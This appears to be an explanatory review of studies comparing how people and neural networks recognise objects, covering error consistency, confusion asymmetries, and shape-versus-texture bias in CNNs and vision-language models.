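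The experiment used 3D models of 51 kinds of object, shown without a background. EfficientNet, a CNN that does unusually well on odd poses, labelled 180 random rotations of each object. The test images were one upright view of each object, one rotated view that EfficientNet recognised and, for 45 of the objects, one rotated view that it got wrong. Twenty-four people saw each image for either 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering checkerboard, and chose between two labels. Afterwards they saw the same images again with no time limit and took two seconds on average.

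With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9 percent of the rotated objects. The best of five pure vision networks scored 70.1 percent, although four of the five had been perfect on the upright views. When people had only a glimpse, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to around the level of the networks, but people and networks still made errors on different images. At least for these pictures, then, the networks are not simply like people who lack time to think.

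Ollikka and colleagues used EfficientNet to help choose the pictures, which could make the networks' errors look less human than they would on a random selection. Networks tend to fail on the same images, so the others will often get wrong the pictures that EfficientNet does. Many of the wrong labels that people and networks had to choose between also came from EfficientNet's mistakes. To check how the selection affected accuracy, Ollikka and colleagues looked only at rotated objects that EfficientNet had recognised. People were still nearly perfect, and the best network reached 82 percent. Each person also saw only 49 images per viewing condition, which is few for a comparison of errors.

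*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that people take longer to recognise an everyday object the further it is turned from upright, whereas a standard network takes the same time for every image. It suggests that recurrent processing in the brain explains the difference, though it is unclear what people do with the extra time. The suggestion may be right, but the results for CORnet-S show that adding recurrent connections to a network does not by itself give it human-like errors.

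The team also tested large vision-language models. GPT-4 and Claude models lost accuracy on rotated objects, as the pure vision networks had, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 percent, close to people with unlimited time. Gemini made almost no errors to compare, so the result cannot show whether it recognised the objects in a human way.

### Images that are new to web-trained models

Blurred and noisy pictures are common online, so *LAION-C* uses six artificial distortions that are rare there. One builds the picture from small photographs laid out as tiles, and another covers it with randomly placed patches from other images. Each distortion comes in five strengths.

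Nineteen people classified 11,400 of these images in the laboratory. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each one, more than ten times as long as in the earlier studies. Averaged over all distortions, they were right 47 percent of the time, and the best person reached 55.2 percent. GPT-4o scored 54.1 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2 percent. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, scored highest, at 67.5 percent.

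The κ between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4 according to the study's main text, or from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption. The researchers infer that recent models have overtaken people by using strategies that people do not use.

Their κ values only weakly support this. Each person saw different images, so each image has only one human response, and we can't calculate how well people agree with one another. A κ of 0.4 might be far below the human ceiling on these images or close to it. Unequal accuracy also limits κ. On pictures covered with geometric shapes, EVA-G was right 81 percent of the time and the average person 34 percent, so κ can't exceed about 0.22 whatever strategy the model uses.

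Other results in the study are better evidence that models can use information people miss. At the highest strength, the pasted patches hide about 92 percent of the object, yet some models name it correctly more often than people do. The researchers think these models use what remains of the background. They also trained a vision transformer on the same kinds of distorted images. Its accuracy on pictures broken up into vertical lines rose from 51 to 94 percent, while the average person scored 44 percent. The images must therefore contain usable information that people largely miss, though this does not prove that models not trained on distorted images use the same information.

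### Mild and severe distortion

The older image sets can still be informative if one separates easy conditions from hard ones. In 2026, Xu and colleagues did this for 14 of the 17 sets from 2021, using their ranking of distortions by human accuracy. They used a statistical clustering method to divide the conditions into four groups, which amount to nearly undistorted, mildly distorted, severely distorted and unrecognisable. They left out the unrecognisable group when comparing models.

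The score for each of the 31 models tested is the average of its κ and misclassification agreement with people, divided by the same average for pairs of people. A score of 1 would mean that the model agrees with people as much as people agree with one another.

Under mild distortion, vision-language models and CNNs scored higher than vision transformers. Under severe distortion, vision-language models and transformers scored about equally, ahead of CNNs. (The paper's introduction swaps CNNs and transformers, but the detailed results agree with the abstract.) Some distortions were exceptions; for instance, transformers were already ahead of CNNs on mildly blurred images. On severe blur and noise, the κ between CNNs and people fell almost to zero.

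CNNs match human errors surprisingly well under mild distortion, given how much they rely on texture. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. Shape and texture usually indicate the same answer when both are visible, so systems that use different cues may succeed and fail on the same images. Alternatively, people may also use texture when it is available. These explanations have opposite implications for whether CNNs recognise images the way people do, and the errors alone don't distinguish between them.

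Accuracy may also have affected the ranking. Transformers were often more accurate than the other models on lightly distorted images, and on easy images a more accurate model has a lower maximum κ. Architecture alone may not explain the ranking, because the vision-language models were also trained on far more images, and the group of transformers includes EfficientNet, which is a CNN.

People's errors changed with difficulty. Under mild distortion, they tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer, as if something in the image had misled them. Under severe distortion, they chose the same wrong answer much less often, and for some distortions they also agreed less on which images they got wrong. Averaging over all levels of distortion therefore mixes errors that come largely from the image with errors that depend more on the viewer.

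No model came close to the human ceiling in either group. Vision-language models performed most consistently, but the ones tested were versions of CLIP and a related model, BLIP, not large commercial assistants.

### Commercial models and the human ceiling

*More Accurate, Less Human*, by Athreya and Malladi (2026), tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families. It compared the models' errors with those of the original ten observers on 80 silhouettes from the earlier studies. The commercial models classified each silhouette once, choosing from the usual sixteen categories.

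People were right on 71.9 percent of these silhouettes, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Only four of those 34 also reached the human ceiling of 0.489. The other 30 had a median κ of about 78 percent of the ceiling. A selection shows how loosely the two measures are connected:

| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
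| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 82.1% | 0.478 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 66 of the 80 silhouettes and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 62, but the silhouettes Opus 4.6 missed were much more often ones that people also found hard. SigLIP, which learns to match images and text much like CLIP, was considerably more accurate than CLIP but less consistent with people. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that uses CLIP to process images, was slightly less accurate than people but had the highest κ of the seven open models that answer in words.

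Newer versions were not reliably more human-like. In the Claude Opus series, κ was 0.431 for version 4.5 and 0.589, 0.329 and 0.389 for the next three. Either small changes in training strongly affect which silhouettes a model misses, or 80 images are too few to measure κ well.

The small number of images is a serious limitation. With a fifth as many images as a 400-image test, confidence intervals are more than twice as wide. The 23 commercial models average about 0.43, and a few could score above 0.489 by chance even if all had the same underlying agreement with people. GPT-5.4 Pro exceeds the ceiling by only 0.004, and that figure excludes six silhouettes for which it gave no usable answer. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds it by more, but its interval also includes the ceiling. Athreya and Malladi therefore describe the result as parity with people, not superiority.

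Another concern is that the models' training data may have included the silhouettes and the human answers, which have been public since 2020 at the latest. Memorising the correct labels would not produce this result, because it would help a model with silhouettes that people find hard, which would raise its accuracy and lower its κ. Memorising the human answers could raise κ, but a model seems unlikely to use them when asked to name an object. A more plausible concern is that the models have seen so many other silhouettes, for example in logos and clip art, that these images no longer test how they handle something unfamiliar.

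People also saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, while the models had no comparable limit. With more time, people might recognise more silhouettes. They might also agree more with one another, as they did in the HumanVQA study, which would raise the ceiling. The result therefore shows only that the four models match people who saw each image briefly.

The result seems to conflict with the finding of Xu and colleagues that no model comes near the human ceiling, but the two studies have few models in common, and Xu and colleagues did not test silhouettes. The choice of images seems to matter at least as much as the age of the models. CLIP, released in 2021, reaches 93 percent of the ceiling on the 80 silhouettes. Silhouettes were also one of the five image sets on which the 2021 study found that more accurate models made more human-like errors. These results give no reason to expect the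 same on noisy or scrambled images, and finding out would require testing the commercial models on them.

CLIP's score also depends on the method used to get answers from it. Athreya and Malladi used the other 80 silhouettes to build an average representation of each category, then assigned each test image to the nearest one. With the same method, ResNet-50 scored 73.8 percent. In 2020 it had scored 54 percent on the full set of 160, using the categories it had learned from photographs. The κ values for networks tested this way are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones. The commercial models answered a question about each image, without using the other silhouettes.

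The agreement on silhouettes did not carry over to another task in the same study, in which models saw three photographs of objects and had to pick the odd one out. The study scored their answers against the choice most people made. Claude Opus 4.6 matched that choice 40 percent of the time, while always picking the same position would have matched it 39 percent of the time.

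## Which category is mistaken for which

A network might call almost everything it misses a dog. Error consistency (κ) would not reveal this, since it ignores which wrong label an observer chose, but a confusion matrix would. Suppose a person and a network each label 100 bears, 100 cats and 100 dogs:

| True category | Person: bear | cat | dog | Network: bear | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
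| Bear | 80 | 8 | 12 | 70 | 2 | 28 |
| Cat | 7 | 80 | 13 | 2 | 70 | 28 |
| Dog | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The person and the network each get 240 of the 300 images right. The person's 60 errors are spread over all three labels, but the network answers "dog" in 56 of its 60 errors. The network also confuses bears and dogs in only one direction, labelling 28 bears as dogs but no dogs as bears.

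A confusion matrix doesn't show which images of bears the network got wrong, so two systems could have identical matrices but fail on different images. Comparing wrong labels image by image requires a measure such as the misclassification agreement of Xu and colleagues.

### Matching on objects but not on images

*Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) found that CNNs matched people on which objects are hard to tell apart, but not on which images are hard. The study collected about 927,000 trials from 1,472 people tested online and about 836,000 from five macaque monkeys.

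The researchers made 2,400 images by placing 3D models of 24 objects on unrelated photographic backgrounds, with random position, size and rotation. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by pictures of two objects to choose between. The 276 possible pairs came in random order, so nobody could prepare for a particular choice. The networks included AlexNet, ResNet and Inception-v3. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network to recognise the 24 objects.

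For each pair of objects, the team calculated how well an observer could tell the two apart. They then correlated a network's scores with those of the pooled human participants and corrected for noise:

consistency = r(network, people) / √(reliability of network × reliability of people)

Reliability is the correlation between scores from two random halves of a system's trials. A perfect copy of the human pool would therefore be expected to score 1, no matter how noisy the data are.

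The team repeated the comparison for 240 individual images, this time subtracting the average for each object so that a network could not score well just because the same objects were difficult for it.

| Scores compared | Five other people | Monkeys | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of objects | 0.94 | 0.77 | above 0.8 |
| Individual images | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Individual images, separately for each wrong option | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

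Every CNN scored above 0.8 on pairs of objects, while a model that compared raw pixels reached only 0.41. On individual images, even the best network, Inception-v3, fell well short of the monkeys.

The pattern of human scores across individual images is stable. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior* reports a correlation of 0.90 between human scores collected in two different settings. It also reports that marmosets were nearly as human-like as macaques.

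Rajalingham and colleagues tried to improve Inception-v3 by imitating the uneven resolution of the retina, changing the final classifier, and training on millions of images made in the same way as the test images. None of these changes significantly raised its consistency with people. The networks also differed from people on largely the same images as one another, much as the CNNs in the κ studies made errors on the same images.

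Pooling over images thus hid a difference between networks and people. The comparison of pairs also gave each pair a single score, which hid which category was mistaken for which. In the example above, averaging the two directions gives a bear–dog error rate of 11 percent for the person and 14 percent for the network, so they look much more alike than they are.

### Breadth and strength

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) reanalyses the 2018 data of Geirhos and colleagues to study the direction of errors. The data cover sixteen categories, twelve kinds of image manipulation and about 83,000 human trials. The networks were three standard CNNs (GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19) and many versions of ResNet-50 trained on distorted images.

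For each pair of categories, the researchers took the gap between the two directions of error, such as the share of bears called dogs minus the share of dogs called bears, ignoring the sign. They then calculated two numbers:

breadth = pairs with a non-zero gap / all pairs

strength = average gap among the pairs with a non-zero gap

In the three-category example, all three of the person's pairs have a gap, so breadth is 1. The gaps are 2, 1 and 3 percentage points, which makes strength 0.02. The network mistakes bears for cats as often as cats for bears, so only two of its three pairs have a gap. Its breadth is 0.67 and its strength is 0.28.

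Sixteen categories make 120 pairs. Breadth averaged 0.712 for people and 0.535 for all the networks together, while strength was 0.042 for people and 0.141 for networks. Caglar and colleagues conclude that people have weak one-way tendencies between many categories, whereas networks have strong ones between fewer.

They also calculated an overall asymmetry index, which is 0 if every confusion is equally common in both directions and about 1.41 if no pair is confused in both directions.

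| Observer | Breadth | Strength | Index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 | 1.04 | 56% |
| Standard CNNs | about 0.45 | 0.12 or more | 1.32–1.34 | 50–52% |
| Trained on one distortion ("specialised") | 0.503 | 0.030 | 1.02 | 79% |
| Trained on several distortions ("all-noise") | 0.583 | 0.025 | 1.01 | 78% |

The specialised and all-noise networks match people on the index, but their errors are organised differently. Robustness training lowered strength to slightly below the human level without restoring breadth. Someone looking only at the index would have concluded that training had made the networks' errors human-like.

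These networks' errors cover fewer of the 120 pairs than people's errors do, but some of this gap is expected because the networks make about half as many errors.

The standard CNNs' most common wrong answer changed with the way the images were altered. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues noticed that ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost everything under strong uniform noise, but "dog" or "bird" when they scrambled an image's phases. Caglar and colleagues later found the same kind of shift across networks. The most common wrong answer was the same in 73 percent of conditions for people, compared with only 21 to 46 percent for individual networks.

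### Whether trial numbers explain the difference

Breadth counts any gap above a trillionth, so it can be high even without real one-way tendencies. Suppose an observer has a 10 percent chance of calling a bear a dog, and the same chance of calling a dog a bear. In a test with 60 images of each, the two error counts will differ by chance about 88 percent of the time, and the pair will then count as asymmetric.

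A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In a typical condition, five or six people together saw about 55 images per category. With that many images, an observer who was right 56 percent of the time, like the people in the study, and spread errors evenly over the wrong labels would have a breadth of about 0.77 and a strength of about 0.03 by chance alone. The human results were 0.71 and 0.04. People do seem to have some real tendencies, since the same category so often attracts most of their errors, but their breadth and strength are weak evidence of them.

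The networks' scores also depend on the number of trials, so interpreting both measures requires knowing how many images went into each matrix. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues ran each standard CNN on seven sets of images, each as large as the set one person saw. If the reanalysis combined all seven, a typical matrix had 70 images per category. A network with no preferred direction would then have a breadth of about 0.81 and a strength of 0.03, far from the CNNs' actual 0.45 and 0.12 or more. If it used only one set, with 10 images per category, the same network would score about 0.42 and 0.12, close to the actual values.

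Pooling people could also inflate breadth, because several people with different strong habits could look like one person with many weak ones. Caglar and colleagues partly control for this by randomly thinning the pooled human data to the number of trials one person completed. Breadth fell to 0.33, almost the same as the 0.32 for individuals, so pooling different people adds little to breadth beyond the effect of the extra trials. But because this control compares people only with other people, it does not show that one person's errors are broader than a network's at equal trial numbers. The researchers also describe breadth as a property of the population.

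They argue that low strength, by contrast, holds for individuals, whose averages ranged from 0.024 to 0.043. These figures are hard to reconcile with the original experiment. In most conditions, each person saw 10 images per category, so a single error changes a proportion by 0.1 and almost any non-zero gap must be at least that large. The individual figures may come from data combined over several distortion levels. If so, comparing them with the networks' results for single levels is biased against the networks.

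Two other results are better evidence that the standard CNNs concentrate their errors. The reanalysis compared the share of errors going to the most common wrong label with the share expected by chance for the same number of errors. The excess was 0.281 for networks and 0.086 for people. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues measured how evenly observers used the sixteen labels, calculating this for each person before averaging so that different people's habits could not cancel out. People used the labels almost equally often, while the CNNs increasingly favoured a few labels as the images got worse.

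The evidence is weaker for newer models. Caglar and colleagues also analysed 15 networks from the 2021 benchmark, including CLIP and other models whose κ with people was relatively high. Six of these more human-like models had an average breadth of 0.495, against 0.923 for people. The researchers combined distortion levels to get more data, but still had only about 77 trials per category for each model, compared with 308 for the pooled human participants. Having fewer trials lowers breadth and raises both strength and the asymmetry index, which reaches its maximum of 1.41 if a matrix contains just one error.

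Breadth also rises closely with the number of errors in these models. BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, were right 39 percent of the time and had the highest breadth, at 0.720. The two most accurate groups were right about 70 percent of the time and had the lowest breadth, at 0.451 and 0.469. A fairer test would use only 77 human trials per category and compare models and people of similar accuracy.

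### Linking confusions to information

Caglar and colleagues also asked whether the pattern of confusions affects how well a system performs as recognition gets harder. They used rate-distortion theory, which describes the trade-off between keeping information and tolerating errors. The "rate" is how much information an answer gives about the true category, in bits. With sixteen equally common categories, it is 4 bits for a perfect observer and 0 for one who guesses blindly. "Distortion" here means the average penalty for an observer's errors, not distortion of the images.

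The first step is to estimate a cost for each confusion from the confusion matrix. The method assumes that observers avoid costly errors, so if someone often calls bears dogs but hardly ever calls them ovens, "oven" gets the higher cost. A computer then works out how an ideal observer with these costs would answer:

probability of an answer ∝ overall frequency of the answer × exp(−λ × cost)

The number λ sets how strongly the ideal observer avoids high-cost errors. When λ is near zero, the picture has almost no influence on the answer. When it is large, the observer almost always gives the answer with the lowest cost, which is normally the correct one. The researchers repeat the calculation for 50 values of λ between 0.001 and 1,000 and plot information against average cost.

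Three measures summarise the resulting curve: its typical slope, how much the slope varies (its curvature) and the area under it. A larger area means the system keeps more information at a given level of error. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, interpret low curvature as a sign of gradual decline in performance and high curvature as a sign of sudden collapse. In that study, CLIP's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but its curve was steeper and more curved. The size of the curvature warrants caution because it changed by up to four orders of magnitude with the range of λ in the confusion study.

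Accuracy explains most of the relationships between asymmetry and these curves, because a system that recognises little tends to have both one-sided errors and a small area. Among the networks trained on distorted images, the correlation between the asymmetry index and the area was −0.73, but it became positive when the researchers controlled for accuracy. With the same control, people and the standard CNNs showed no reliable relationship. These groups were much smaller, though, so the analysis could have missed weak effects.

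Simulations with artificial observers, whose costs were known, separated the pattern of errors from accuracy. Some observers had weak one-way biases between many categories, and others had strong biases towards a few. With accuracy controlled for, increasing the biases enlarged the area in the first group and reduced it in the second, so the effect of one-way bias can depend on how it is spread.

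The simulations show that this could happen in real vision systems, but not that it does. They also revealed a problem with estimating costs from confusion matrices. When biases were weak and widespread, the method partly recovered their direction, with a typical correlation of up to 0.44 between true and estimated values. When errors went mostly to a few categories, the correlation was about zero, even with 1,000 trials per category. The estimated costs are least reliable for the kind of errors that standard CNNs make. Breadth and strength avoid this problem because they are calculated directly from the confusion matrix.

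## Cue-conflict tests of shape and texture

Cue-conflict tests show which features of an image led an observer to an answer, whereas a confusion matrix shows only which categories the observer mixes up. The tests use images in which two features suggest different answers, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. An observer who answers "cat" is going by shape, and one who answers "elephant" is going by texture.

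Psychologists studied a similar conflict in children long before anyone tested a network this way. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children an unfamiliar wooden object, called it a "dax", and asked whether each of seven other objects was also a dax, as Scientific American describes. Some had the shape of the dax but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. According to a grant summary on Grantome, two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults all extended the name to objects of the same shape, whatever their size or texture. Psychologists call this preference a shape bias.

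The children were deciding what a new word covers, not recognising a familiar object at a glance. A child may notice that one dax is wood and another is sponge and still give them the same name. The result makes it plausible that people also recognise objects mainly by shape, but that needs a separate test.

### Local edges and overall shape

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, gave two CNNs, VGG-19 and AlexNet, several kinds of pictures in which shape was the best clue to the object, or the only one. The networks chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. VGG-19 did better than AlexNet, but not well:

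| Pictures | First answer matches the shape | Shape among first five answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 5 | 8 |
| 20 glass figurines | 0 | 2 |
| 40 outline drawings | 0 | 2 |
| 40 black silhouettes | 12 | 20 |

People had no trouble with any of these sets, but VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site". Its first or second answer for 14 of the outline drawings was "envelope", probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white. When the researchers made the silhouettes red instead of black, the number with a correct label among the model's top five answers fell from 20 to 9, and the model labelled a red cannon "fire engine".

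Still, the network must have used outlines somehow to get half of the black silhouettes right. Baker and colleagues suspected that it relied on short stretches of contour, such as the claw of a hammer, and ignored how the parts fit together. This would also explain why it did better on manufactured objects than on animals, whose parts look more alike across species.

To test the idea, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and altered them in two ways. In one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local contours. In the other they kept the overall shape and gave it a sawtooth edge. Ten people saw each version for one second and wrote down what they saw.

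| Silhouettes | VGG-19, correct label in first five | People |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The opposite patterns are good evidence that people and the network relied on different aspects of these outlines. But the test used only six objects, and rearranging the parts did affect the network. On average, it gave the correct label a probability 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes. The sawtooth edge also added a misleading cue, since many of the network's answers were curly-haired or wiry dogs. A network with some information about overall shape could fail in the same way if local cues outweighed it. Baker and colleagues discuss this possibility in general terms and call it the "latency problem". Their results are better evidence for the claim in their title, that the networks do not classify by global shape, than for their further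 conclusion that the networks do not represent it at all.

### Making the images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested two explanations of how CNNs recognise objects. In the first, early layers detect edges and later layers assemble them into shapes. In the second, CNNs rely mainly on surface texture. Small patches of an image often contain enough information to classify it. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, had the right ImageNet label among its top five answers for 70 percent of photographs, compared with 93 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

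Tests with silhouettes and line drawings can't distinguish between the explanations, because a network might fail on these images simply because they look so unlike photographs. So the team wanted images that had more natural statistics and contained both shape and texture cues.

They took shapes from 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the usual sixteen categories, and textures from another 48 images, three per category. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects were pictures filled with copies of the object, such as many bottles side by side. The researchers replaced any source image that any of the study's four networks misclassified. Otherwise, a network might have ignored a texture only because it could not recognise it.

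The next step was style transfer, a technique that uses a trained CNN to give one picture the look of another. Each filter in the CNN responds more strongly at some positions in a picture than at others. The pattern of responses across positions describes the picture's content, or what is where. For the style, the method calculates how strongly each pair of filters, i and j, responds together:

G(i, j) = Σ response of i × response of j

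The sum runs over all positions, so G depends on which features occur together but not on where they occur in the picture. It therefore roughly captures texture rather than shape. A computer then gradually adjusts the pixels of a new image until its content resembles the cat photograph's and its G resembles the elephant skin's.

Pairing 160 shapes with 48 textures would give 7,680 images, too many for one laboratory session. The team instead made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, both cues come from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture. These images contain no conflict, so they don't count toward the score.

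### Calculating shape bias

Ten people and the four networks each classified all 1,280 images. Each person took 47 minutes, seeing each image for the usual brief exposure and having a second and a half to click on a category. The experimenters asked them to choose the object they saw and told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue:

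shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies the 1,200 images that contain a conflict, and its answer matches the shape 200 times, the texture 600 times and neither 400 times. Its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 600), or 25 percent. The calculation excludes the 400 answers that match neither cue, such as "bottle" for the cat with elephant skin.

Many answers can match neither cue. Of VGG-19's first answers to the 40 textured silhouettes of Baker and colleagues, five matched the shape and four the texture. The formula gives a shape bias of 56 percent and excludes the other 31 answers. People named the shape on 77.5 percent of the cue-conflict images and hardly ever named the texture, so roughly a fifth of their answers are excluded too.

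Papers also average shape bias in different ways, so small differences between their scores may mean little. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, calculates a shape bias for each category and reports the median.

### People and networks in the original study

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
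| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks classified images by texture more often than by shape. AlexNet, the oldest, had the weakest texture bias, so gains in ImageNet accuracy after 2012 had not made networks more human-like in this respect. Much deeper networks were also biased towards texture, as was a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81 percent, so the texture bias is not built into the architecture.

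People might have chosen shape because they thought the task required it. To check, Geirhos and colleagues gave two more groups of ten people explicit instructions. Those told to go by shape answered almost exactly like those with neutral instructions. Those told to ignore shape and go by texture still had a shape bias of about 70 percent. People therefore seem to use shape by default, and they find it hard to use texture instead when they see an image only briefly.

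The networks' preference for texture was weaker on another kind of conflict image, a silhouette cut out of a texture and placed on a white background. Baker and colleagues had found a fairly even split on similar images. When they compared only the probabilities that VGG-19 gave to the two relevant labels, the texture label scored higher on 23 images and the shape label on 17. Part of the difference may arise because style transfer also fills the background with texture, an objection that Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The direction of the networks' preference is therefore more certain than its size.

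### Later models

Shape bias rose as the field moved beyond standard CNNs. In the 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues found that vision transformers were more shape-biased than most CNNs. Adversarial training also raised ResNet-50's shape bias, and stronger training raised it more. This made ResNet-50 more shape-biased than nearly all the other models, but none of the 52 models was as shape-biased as people.

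In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) extended the test to vision-language models that answer in words. They showed each model the 1,280 images with the question "Which option best describes the image?" and a lettered list of the sixteen categories. The models included GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and many open models, all now several generations old. Their shape bias ranged from 53 to 74 percent, compared with about 60 percent for a large CLIP transformer. When the researchers asked for a short description of the image instead, the average score changed little, but many individual models' scores shifted noticeably.

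GPT-4V was an outlier, with a stronger preference for texture than most of the others. It also refused to answer for 131 of the images. The score excludes refusals, as it does answers that match neither cue.

In tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, adding a language model to a vision encoder changed the shape bias of individual models but did not increase it overall. Most of the vision-language models they studied feed the output of a vision encoder, often CLIP, into a language model. For eleven of them, the study also tested the encoder alone. Five of the complete models had a higher shape bias than their encoders and six had a lower one. The differences ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points and averaged almost exactly zero. Gavrikov and colleagues describe vision-language models as more shape-biased than pure vision models and suggest that language contributes to this, but these results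 give only limited support to that suggestion.

Language could still matter while the encoder is learning. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guidance from language made small vision networks rely less on texture and more on shape on a similar set of conflict images.

In 2024, the only models that Gavrikov and colleagues knew to have reached the human level were image generators used as classifiers, which Priyank Jaini and colleagues had tested. An image generator normally turns a description into a picture. To classify a picture, a researcher can add noise to it, have the generator remove the noise once for each possible description, such as "a cat" or "an elephant", and choose the description that gives the best reconstruction. The generator never learns to tell the categories apart directly, and it has to reconstruct the whole picture, so a single patch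 of fur may help it less than it helps a standard classifier.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) examines models trained both to classify and to generate images, in different proportions. It also finds that generative models favour shape much more strongly, although the preference varies widely between object categories. These models can adjust a picture step by step to make it more typical of what they have learned. Depending on the training mix, the adjustments either strengthened the preference for shape or pushed the picture towards texture.

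### Changing the preference with a prompt

A vision-language model can also receive an instruction, much as the people in the control experiment did. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify either the shape or the texture in each image. They also had a language model write new prompts, which it revised repeatedly after seeing the shape bias and accuracy each one produced. The most effective prompts moved InternVL-Chat 1.1, an open model, across a range of 23 percentage points:

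| Observer | Instruction | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | Neutral | 96% |
| People | Go by texture | about 70% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Best prompt for shape | 72% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Best prompt for texture | 49% |

People trying to ignore shape still chose it about as often as the model did when the prompt favoured shape. Prompts for texture generally had more effect than prompts for shape, and accuracy barely fell. However, the language model searched for its prompts using the same images used for the final scores, so these prompts might have less effect on new images.

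In three open models, the probability of the shape answer or the texture answer was usually close to 0 or 1. If LLaVA-NeXT 7B had been weighing both cues, its top two answers should often have included both, but they did for only 17.7 percent of the images. The researchers infer that the encoder passes on information about both cues and the language model then suppresses one.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, applied the method to much newer open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. They left out shape against texture and constructed seven other conflicts. One kind of image, for example, combines the coarse, blurry structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. Ten people judged each image online. Four of the conflicts give an idea of the results with a neutral question:

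| Preference | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse structure over fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Object over a word written across it | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| Foreground over background | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| Left over right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |

The first conflict is the closest to shape against texture, and no model in the study preferred coarse structure nearly as strongly as people did. Part of that gap may come from the screens people used, since fine detail is harder to see in a small or distant picture. The researchers note that a strong preference for coarse structure usually indicates such conditions. All three models in the table favoured the foreground, as people did, but less strongly. On the other two conflicts, the models differed from one another at least as much as from people,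 so they do not share a single "machine-like" way of weighing cues.

Prompts could direct these models almost perfectly to the left half of a picture or to the written word, but were much less effective at directing them to coarse structure. The four models with optimised prompts chose coarse structure at most 67.5 percent of the time, less often than people did without any prompt. This time the researchers searched for prompts on one set of categories and tested them on another. Larger models followed the prompts better, whereas the 2024 study had found no sign of this.

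The team then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to see whether it contained both answers. The classifiers identified the objects on the left and right almost every time, but were right about coarse and fine structure at most 72 percent of the time. A prompt can select only among features that reach the language model in a usable form, which would explain why prompts worked for some conflicts and not for others. Some information about coarse and fine structure was still available, because the researchers could steer two models to either the coarse or the fine answer 87 to 99 percent of the time by adding a few learned inputs to the vision encoder and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

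### Shape bias and errors are separate measurements

A model can have a human-like shape bias and still make different errors from humans. Shape bias is an average over images, so if one observer chose the shape on half the images and the texture on the rest, and another did the reverse, both would score 50 percent. If only shape answers count as correct, their error consistency (κ) would be −1, the lowest possible value.

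Shape bias and κ are also calculated from different answers. Most of people's errors on cue-conflict images match neither cue, so they are left out of the shape bias but count towards κ. A model could match the human shape bias exactly and still fail on different images than people do.

This happens in practice, at least between two models, LLaVA-NeXT 7B and its CLIP encoder. Their shape biases differ by just 0.2 percentage points, but their κ on the cue-conflict images is 0.675, well below 1, even though the encoder is part of LLaVA-NeXT.

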